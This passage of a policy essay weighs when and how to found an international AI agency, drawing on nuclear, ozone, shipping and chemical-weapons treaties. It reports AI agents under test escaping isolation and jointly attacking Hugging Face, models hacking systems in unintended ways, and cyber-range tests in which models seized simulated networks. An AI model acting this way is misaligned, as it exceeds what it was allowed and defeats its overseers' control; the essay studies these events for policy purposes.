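| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No rules on mining | Little harm | Mining ban, 32 years later |

None of these bodies ended because its founders had misunderstood the technology. That counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, that an agency aimed at the wrong problem will go uncorrected and block a better one. States at least partly corrected all three bodies they founded, and the IAEA's early weakness did not stop the Europeans from building their own inspection system.

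The harm also depended on how much the founders had specified. The seabed negotiators set terms for particular companies, metals and payments, and had to replace many of those terms before the Authority opened. The IAEA's general power to apply safeguards on request proved more useful than its detailed clauses about storage. In AI policy since 2023, broad categories of risk have likewise lasted better than exact numbers.

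Speed is a much bigger problem. The corrections took between 12 and 40 years, and the worked example assumed that members could correct an agency at once. Suppose instead that the danger from AI will need policing for 20 years and that members are certain to correct a wrongly aimed agency after 12. The agency would be worth 52 rather than 100, because it would have only eight good years. Founding now would then be worth 76 on average, and waiting would be better if the risk of being too late were below 24%. With immediate correction, waiting would never be better. If the correction took longer than 20 years, it would be worth nothing, and the limit would return to 40%. (This ignores any years of protection lost by waiting.)

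Nuclear inspectors had time to correct their system slowly because only a handful of countries acquired bombs in the forty years before the Additional Protocol. The Seabed Authority also had time because nobody was mining the seabed. An AI agency that took even 12 years to fix would spend most of that time inspecting systems that nobody used any more.

These agencies also had limited means to do harm while they were wrong. An idle board in Vienna, for example, wasted some diplomats' time. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, could lead to a mistaken military strike, which no later amendment could undo.

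### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four cases are too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Bodies that survive keep archives and employ officials who write their histories, so they are easier to find than those that failed. A fuller list would probably make early founding look worse. The Moon Agreement of 1979, one of the less successful examples, applied the idea of common heritage to the Moon's resources long before anybody could mine them. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Zaidi and Dafoe mention proposals for the international control of aviation, made between the two world wars and during the second, which few people now remember.

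Some of the harm from waiting to found an agency is hard to see, because nobody can list the conflicts that the agency would have prevented. Historians can more easily describe what went wrong at an agency that was founded, such as the Seabed Authority.

Even the well-studied cases allow different conclusions. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, since a large shock might have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore recommend giving less weight to the plan's failure and studying how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from that failure. But it also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the leaks from the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems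 arrive. He argues that ideas would leak even from a very secure project, so rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

AI also differs from nuclear material in what inspectors can count. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as "a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials", and those materials are unevenly spread around the world. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Engineers can argue about the exact amount, but it does not shrink every year, as the computation needed for a given AI model does. Stolen plutonium also leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original.

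Computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to uranium, but Iraq's secret nuclear programme suggests that counting them would not be enough. An agency that inspected only the data centres that states declared could miss secret work, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991, and chips do not leave radioactive dust for inspectors to find. The biggest data centres would be hard to hide, but a developer could run a forbidden project on declared chips, much as Iraq hid part of its work at a site that inspectors were already visiting.

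Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead AI development and sell their products worldwide. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what an atomic bomb could do, while the dangers of advanced AI may remain disputed until very late. A country gains little from more bombs once it can absorb an attack and still destroy its enemy, but there is no obvious point at which it would have enough AI.

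The political contrast is less one-sided. In 1946 the superpowers had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers had more in common and better information. Relations between the United States and China give some reason to doubt that they have more in common, but each certainly knows more about the other's AI companies than Truman knew about Stalin's bomb program.

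Inspecting AI might reveal more secrets than inspecting nuclear material did. Stalin feared that foreign inspectors would expose Soviet military weaknesses, but an inspector who weighed plutonium learned little about how to design a weapon. An inspector who examined a frontier model closely enough to judge its dangers might learn how to build one, or copy it. States would have reason to refuse that access even if they agreed completely about the risk.

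## How long founding an agency takes, and what a warning changes

States that agreed to admit AI inspectors would still wait years for them to arrive. Somebody has to start talks, diplomats have to agree on a text, and enough states have to ratify it for it to enter into force. The agency then has to hire staff, write procedures and gain access to sites. Any of these four stages can take up most of the founding time, and a warning event may speed up one while the others stay slow.

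### Where the years go

| Agreement | First proposal or warning | Formal talks began | Text agreed | In force | First inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 1972, under the first of its safeguards agreements |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
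| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | None; states report their own figures |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | April 1986 | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | None |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2020 | February 2022 | May 2025, without its annex | Not yet | None planned |

The IAEA took about eight years to get from formal talks to first inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty about seven, and the Chemical Weapons Convention 17. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took that long even though the IAEA already existed and could do the inspections. The start dates are partly a matter of judgement, since diplomats often discuss a subject for years before anyone presents a draft.

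The delays came at different stages. Negotiators finished the IAEA's Statute within three years of Eisenhower's speech, but the first inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway, took place five years after the Statute entered into force. In 1958 Ireland proposed stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but the superpowers did not put forward draft treaties until 1965. Negotiators spent 12 years on the text of the chemical weapons treaty, partly because the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987.

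Some of this time is easier to save than the rest, because preparation can begin before the treaty takes effect. After governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote procedures and trained inspectors while it waited for ratifications. The inspectors started work within weeks of the convention's entry into force.

The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions is a more extreme case. States adopted it in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. A preparatory body has built about 300 monitoring stations worldwide, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An AI agency could probably also start work with engineers and measuring equipment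 before its founding treaty takes effect. But if that treaty required ratification by every country with a leading AI company, any one of those countries could prevent the agency from ever gaining its strong powers.

### What the fast cases had in common

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August to draft a convention on early notification. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later, six months after the explosion.

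The drafters had several advantages. The IAEA gave them a secretariat and a place to meet, and it had already issued guidelines in 1985 on what states should report about such accidents. They also decided that the convention would take effect once three states had agreed to be bound. Above all, the duty was light. A government has to tell the IAEA and the countries at risk promptly if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. Nearly every government could also imagine needing such a warning from a neighbour.

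But the convention did nothing to make reactors safer. In practice, the country that has the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, no inspector checks that decision, and there are no penalties for failing to report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. States did not agree on a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It entered into force in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl, and relies on states reviewing one another's reports.

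The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that a fast agreement can bind states. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, talks on the protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it nine months later. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. However, officials had been negotiating about the ozone layer since 1982 and had finished a framework convention two months before the news of the hole. The few companies that made the chemicals could also expect to sell the substitutes. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, but none of them has a substitute to sell if governments restrict frontier models.

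Governments have set up intrusive inspections even faster, though without a negotiated treaty. The Security Council set the ceasefire terms for Iraq on 3 April 1991, and nuclear inspectors with the wider powers were working there by the middle of May. Iraq had little choice because it had just lost a war. The United States and China, which can each veto a Security Council resolution, will not be in that position over AI.

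### A disaster that did not speed things up

Fear alone does not make governments negotiate quickly. The coronavirus pandemic took longer to produce a treaty than Chernobyl did, even though it killed millions of people and leaders were calling for an agreement before the end of 2020. The World Health Assembly adopted one on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left the hardest part to an annex that states are still negotiating.

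The annex would create a system for quickly sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. States had intended to finish it by May 2026. In November they reaffirmed a new goal of having it ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). States cannot sign the main agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. That is unlikely to happen before 2028, about eight years after the pandemic began.

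The delegates also still disagree about what should count as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a week of talks in September covered the question and ended without consensus. Some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries and is sympathetic to their caution.

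The difference between the two cases probably has more to do with what governments had to give up than with how afraid they were. After Chernobyl, they promised to share information with one another. The pandemic annex would determine who hands over valuable samples and who receives scarce vaccines, so every clause favors some countries over others. An AI agreement might contain both kinds of promise. States could agree on incident reports within months of a warning, while limits on training or rights to enter a company's laboratory would take longer to negotiate, like the annex.

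### Eight months of tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack, partly by having them try to take over simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to take it over. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

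AISI said then that it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, so it built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its two successors succeeded in every run they completed.

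Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and a security firm had spent five months designing, building and securing the test range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs in November, at a median cost of $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The models might do worse against a company whose security team was watching.

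Even so, the models went from occasional success on a weak network to consistent success on a hardened one in about seven months. Of the agreements in the table, only the one on early notification took less time to go from formal talks to entry into force. AISI had no foreign governments to consult, but its new test still stopped being useful after its first use.

Governments cannot tell from a test score how much warning time they would have. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be any length up to ten years. If governments began formal talks at the warning and took seven years to found the agency, they would be too late 70% of the time. In the simplest version of the worked example, waiting made sense only if the risk of being too late was below 40%, so they would have to finish in less than four years. If they had drafted the text and trained inspectors beforehand, leaving only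 two years of work, the risk would fall to 20%.

The ten-year figure is invented, and it may be far too long for AI. If warning times were at most three years, even governments with only two years of work left would be too late two times out of three.

### The summer of 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt), published by METR in August 2026, found that about 700 AI agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, another AI company, that July. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Few people would have called this a catastrophe, but it was close to what people in this debate mean by a warning, because a leading developer had lost control of its own systems and outsiders had confirmed it.

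OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and had the outside investigators on its premises eight days later. This was fast, given that no international agency has ever begun an inspection of an AI company, but it depended on OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI agreed the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting choices. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

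Developers also responded quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives.

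The open letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools are meant to help governments set up a slowdown faster if they later need one.

The attack cannot explain all of this. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, and the employees' statement is about AI that builds better AI, which is a different danger from hacking. People were probably preparing the statement before they heard about Hugging Face. The attack may have brought in more signatures and attention, but nobody can tell how much difference it made.

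The signatories also said they were appealing to a government because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios adds that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a politician who slowed the industry would risk many voters' savings.

In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead sponsors of three American state laws on AI safety asked the companies to "immediately establish" a pacing agreement among themselves. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Although these legislators had already passed binding laws, they turned to a voluntary agreement for something this urgent. Amodei called for companies to slow down later that month.

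### The hotline and the accord

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The announcement came about nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which briefly describe a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents without defining an incident or requiring either country to report one. The early notification convention is weak, but it states when a government must report and to whom. The two governments also used different names for the technology, because Trump had begun calling it "super intelligence".

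Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

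The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

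The summer's events plainly influenced the accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of models hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, and one of the accord's commitments is that models should not do this. The diplomats of 1986 similarly dealt first with the Soviet silence that had angered neighbouring countries. A warning draws attention to whatever has just gone wrong, which helps founders choose a target but may not lead them to the most important one. An agency founded in September 2026 would probably have put hacking by AI agents first, but the next disaster could involve a biological weapon.

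Warnings can also fail inside a company. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people who could examine the evidence and respond quickly still did not act on it before the incident.

### Doubts about arms control for AI

Some sceptics think that governments could not control AI in time even if a warning persuaded them to try. Goldstein described the difficulties in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* in June, before the Hugging Face attack. He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that takes no position of its own. He thinks Anthropic was right to raise the alarm and that the world should try to respond collectively, but he expects formidable obstacles.

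Anthropic had itself named four of the obstacles to verification: earlier verification systems took decades to build, AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo, checks would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and chipmakers would have to take part. Goldstein adds China, which he thinks Anthropic ignored. He believes Beijing is determined to erase the American lead in computing power and has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce it.

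The point about decades is only partly right. Anthropic's example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Talks opened in November 1981, broke down for more than a year, and produced a treaty in December 1987. Inspectors were working by July 1988, seven months after the signing and less than seven years after the first meeting. The two countries had built up trust and expertise in earlier negotiations, which is presumably what Anthropic had in mind. Still, an agreement between two governments can move from signature to inspection much faster than a worldwide agency usually does.

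China's agreement to the hotline counts slightly against Goldstein's pessimism. But China gave up almost nothing by agreeing, and he was writing about a pause in development, which China has not agreed to. His doubts about concealment and chips are harder to answer, and no amount of alarm would remove them. A frightened government might sign a treaty in a month, but its engineers would still need a way to tell whether the other side was training a forbidden model.

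### Which side the summer supports

After a fairly small incident, the two leading AI powers agreed on a channel for incidents in about nine weeks, and six companies signed new safety commitments in ten. People who favor waiting can argue that if governments can react this fast, there is less need to build a strong agency beforehand.

The response was quick, but nothing in it was binding. By 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, no state had agreed to inspections, licences or limits. The UN summit at Bridgetown in November had produced only a call for a framework. By contrast, 137 days after Chernobyl, experts had finished drafting a treaty, and governments adopted it 16 days later.

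A defender of waiting could answer that the incident did little damage and that a worse one would bring stronger measures, and may well be right. But early warnings will usually be small or ambiguous, like this one, and if governments accept binding duties only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, then waiting for a warning means waiting for that disaster. On balance, the events of 2026 are evidence against waiting, although they are a single case and the response is only a few months old.

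It doesn't much help people who want a strong agency immediately, either. They need governments to accept without a warning what the same governments declined to accept after one. Companies' competitive fears and the rivalry with China kept the September measures voluntary, and both pressures would also have existed if states had tried to found an agency in 2023.

The United States took one binding step that year, before the attack. According to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The order restricted who could use the models and did not address how safely Anthropic built them, so it is a poor template for an international agency. But officials could issue it on a Friday afternoon because they already had the legal power. Governments also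 moved quickly in Vienna in 1986 and Montreal in 1987 where they already had an organisation, a set of guidelines or a framework treaty to work from. A warning seems to help governments use existing powers and drafts more than it helps diplomats create new ones, which is a reason to prepare both in advance.

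## How adaptive mandates let an agency change its scope

States took between 12 and 40 years to correct the nuclear, seabed and Antarctic regimes, partly because most of the corrections needed a new treaty. An adaptive mandate is a founding text that lets members change an agency's scope or rules without a new treaty. A framework convention is different because states have to ratify each later protocol. Treaties on ozone, shipping and chemical weapons have allowed such changes for decades, and members can correct some mistakes this way much faster than others.

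### Adjustment by majority vote

The Montreal Protocol began with a fairly modest target. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. UNEP's *Article 2*, the 1987 text of these controls, also sets out how members can change them. A proposal must circulate six months before a meeting. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 rule, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total use of the controlled chemicals.

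No parliament has to ratify the decision. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust only the rules for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. They can change the size and timing of the cuts, and the official estimates of how much each chemical damages ozone. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This is one reason they could not simply vote to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

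When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft measurements soon pointed to chlorine from CFCs, and members tightened the controls twice in five years.

| Decision | Target for the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Original text, September 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
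| London adjustment, June 1990 | None by 2000, with limited exceptions |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | None by 1996, with limited exceptions |

The London adjustment took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a little over eight months after members agreed to it. An amendment they adopted at the same meeting to add more chemicals did not take effect until August 1992. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds of adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Nearly all of them tightened the rules, so the ozone treaty offers little evidence about whether members would relax a control that had become unnecessary.

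### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to have great trouble updating its rules. Governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but two thirds of the members had to formally accept each one before it could take effect. None of the six got enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Most governments probably had no strong objection and never got round to accepting the amendments. In 1974 states had to write a new convention to bring the changes into force.

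Under the new convention, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object, rather than only after enough have accepted it. In this procedure, called "tacit acceptance", a committee first adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority. The amendment is then blocked if more than a third of the members object, or if the objecting members own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

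A government that objects does not have to follow the new rule. But according to the text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, other members need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A shipowner may therefore still have to follow the rule to use foreign ports.

States let the convention's technical standards change quickly through tacit acceptance, but they made the powers of inspectors harder to change. Two thirds of the members must expressly accept any change to the convention's main articles or to the first chapter of its annex, which contains the rules on surveying ships and keeping unsafe ones in port.

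Members of the IMO have recently fought over whether to use the procedure at all. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The vote was 63 to 16, according to Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year*. The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, and would have taken effect by tacit acceptance. Several states thought a charge went beyond the convention's scope, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, an association of shipowners. The IMO's lawyers had advised that members could use the convention to impose a charge if they chose.

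When members met to adopt the framework that October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead. BIMCO thought this could have delayed the rules for years or kept them from ever taking effect. Some deadlines might have passed before the rules became law. The Trump administration had threatened supporters of the framework with tariffs and sanctions. Before members could vote on the procedure, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and members agreed to suspend the meeting for a year.

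They did not adopt the framework in December 2026 either. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that members agreed only on an outline for new rules, which would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's secretary-general said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. Tacit acceptance spares governments from having to ratify rules they do not object to, but it is much less effective at overcoming strong opposition from powerful states.

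### A broad ban with short lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates what it bans from what inspectors check. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a suitable amount. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody can legally put it in a bomb. Three lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. A newly invented poison is banned as a weapon even if it is on none of these lists.

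Article XV of the convention sets out how members can change the lists. The OPCW's Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. If it supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes, and it normally binds everyone 180 days after the official notice. The whole process takes about a year. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all members. Ordinary amendments are much harder to pass, because a single vote against defeats them.

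Members did not change the lists between 1997 and 2020, even though people had written publicly about novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but had no information it could verify. In March 2018, somebody used a novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A second poisoning nearby that June killed a woman.

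The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries for the lists in October 2018, and Russia made separate proposals. The council backed the Western proposal and rejected Russia's. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. After Russia modified its package, the conference adopted both sets by consensus in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, which was 20 months after the first formal proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

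Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was still not on the lists. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that members had just added. Using it was still illegal because the general definition covered it, but the gap in the lists affected declarations and routine inspections. Kelle points out the limits of lists and recommends that members reaffirm the broad definition.

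### Panels whose findings start a review

The Montreal Protocol has also required expert panels to assess its controls against the evidence at least every four years since 1990, according to the *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. Members have to base their adjustments on these assessments. The panels can't change a limit themselves, but their reports give members a regular occasion to do so.

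One panel dealt with technology. Before the treaty, American studies had concluded that CFC use could be cut by at most 25% (RAND) or 50% (the National Academy of Sciences), whatever the price. People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to answer the industry. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the treaty, credits the technology panel with overcoming this obstacle.

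The chemical weapons board had less influence in 2011, partly because it had so little information. An AI panel could easily have the same problem. *International AI Institutions* cites a warning from Bak-Coleman and others that restricted access to data would make digital technologies much harder to assess than the climate. A panel that received an agency's inspection results would be better informed.

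### What an AI agency could put in an annex

An AI treaty could combine these methods, with a core text that states have to ratify and annexes that they can change more easily.

| Part of the mandate | Where it could sit | How members could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The harms the agency exists to prevent | Core text, in broad terms | Ratified amendment |
| Inspection rights, orders to halt, penalties, voting rules | Core text | Ratified amendment |
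| List of dangerous capabilities | Annex | Council recommendation, with a conference vote if anyone objects |
| Compute thresholds, required safeguards, reporting deadlines | Annex | Majority vote or tacit acceptance |
| Individual test questions and simulated networks | Neither | Choice of the technical staff, on a panel's advice |

Shipping and chemical weapons both provide precedents for keeping inspection powers in the core. The Chemical Weapons Convention's quick procedure for changes does not apply to the main rules on challenge inspections, in which one member demands a check on another at short notice. Without a similar exclusion, a state might agree to let inspectors read a company's records, and a majority might later vote to let them shut its data centres.

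Even when the core text defines a power, changes to the annex can affect how often the agency can use it. If members lower a compute threshold, the same right of inspection covers more laboratories. A halt is more serious than an inspection, so the core text could require evidence of one of its named harms before the agency orders a halt, regardless of the thresholds in the annex.

### Replacing a compute threshold with a test

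Suppose an agency's core text covers any model that could cause serious harm in another country, and names cyberattacks as one such harm. At first, its annex tells inspectors to examine models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers release 40 models in a year, eight of them above the threshold. Researchers test all 40 and find that 11 can take over a well-defended network without help, but only six of these are above the threshold. Inspectors are therefore examining two models that lack this ability and missing five that have it.

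The agency's panel proposes a new annex covering any model that, with its safeguards switched off, succeeds in at least half of its attempts to take over a network defended to a stated standard. Inspectors would then examine 11 models instead of eight, chosen because they pose this danger.

The new annex might keep a compute threshold as a first filter for which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend. It might require developers to test every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, including during training. If the threshold were too low, some developers would run unnecessary tests.

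If the state where developers built the five smaller models opposes the change, the outcome depends on which treaty the drafters copied.

| Procedure copied | Approximate time from proposal to effect | Effect on the objecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | At least 12 months: six of notice and six after the decision | Bound, if the required majority approves |
| Safety at sea | At least 24 months: six of notice, 12 for objections and six more | Not bound |
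| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 months without an objection; the nerve agents took 20 | Can force a conference vote, but is bound by the result |

A right to opt out would defeat the purpose, because the five models would stay outside the rules. Members could also copy the shipping convention's penalty and ban the sale of an objector's untested models in their markets. That would put pressure on a company that wanted foreign customers, but not on one that gave its models away or built them for its own government.

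Models quickly beat the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which suggests that all three procedures are too slow to keep a specific test up to date. If the agency's annex named a particular network, developers might have models that could beat it before the annex took effect. It would be better for the annex to state the standard of defence and the pass mark, and let staff build new networks as needed. That would give unelected engineers some control over the agency's scope, since a slightly easier network would bring in more models.

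Even taking two years to correct a mistake would be a large improvement on taking 12. In the earlier calculation for a 20-year danger, waiting was better only if the risk of being too late was below 24%. With a two-year correction, that threshold falls to 4%. If half of all mistakes were in the annex and took two years to correct, and half were in the core text and took 12, the threshold would be 14%. These figures assume that one correction is enough, which is optimistic for AI.

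### Objections to elastic mandates

Governments may grant an agency less power if they can't tell what it will later use that power for. An official deciding whether to admit inspectors would have to consider the widest scope that other members might vote for. The shipping dispute gives some support to this worry. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now say mandatory payments fall outside the relevant annex.

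The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol accepted binding majority votes from the start. They knew that a vote could tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covered but could not add new ones. Similar limits might reassure states about an AI agency, but they would also prevent votes from adding dangers that the founders had not foreseen. Automated AI research was missing from the main 2023 lists of AI dangers, and adding it might have required ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly avoids this trade-off by placing a broad duty on states while limiting inspections to listed chemicals. States could likewise accept a general duty to prevent AI from causing serious harm abroad, while inspectors checked only for listed capabilities.

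An agency that can expand its scope may keep expanding it. Each new item on a list can justify more staff, and a body set up to prevent catastrophes could drift into disputes about jobs or copyright. Companies and states can also exploit this flexibility to weaken rules. One option in the new shipping outline would let shipowners meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping, based on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn a return, so companies might profit from missing the emissions targets.

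Voting rules can help prevent one group of states from controlling changes to an agency's scope. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to replace a voting condition based on chemical use, which had favoured the largest users. According to UNEP, an adjustment put to a vote now needs a two-thirds majority overall, as well as separate majorities of developing countries and of other members. An AI agency could similarly require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. If the first group contained only the United States and China, however, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Publishing the evidence for each change would be an easier but weaker safeguard.

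Panels may be too slow for AI. A panel that reported every four years could have published in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and not again until October 2026. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Kemp and others for full assessments every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. Even after a quick report, members still have to go through months of procedure.

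A faster method would be to schedule the changes in advance. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol did this with the 50% cut, which would take effect unless two thirds of the members, accounting for two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly cut its compute threshold to a third of the previous level each year, in line with the estimate in the MIRI draft, unless members voted otherwise. The schedule would keep up with better training methods if the estimate was right, but it would also cover a growing number of harmless models and would not address dangers that had little to do with training compute.

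The ozone treaty may also have adapted well because companies could replace the chemicals it restricted. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, patented a way to make the leading alternative, and that it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) argues that companies set the limits of what governments could do because they had to find substitutes and bring them to market.

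Parson disagrees that substitutes were readily available. He told Grist (2011) that the main companies had considered alternatives "possible in principle" but thought they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. Both accounts can be right, since a company can patent a promising chemical long before it can manufacture it cheaply. The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop affordable substitutes, and the technology panel could report their progress to the members.

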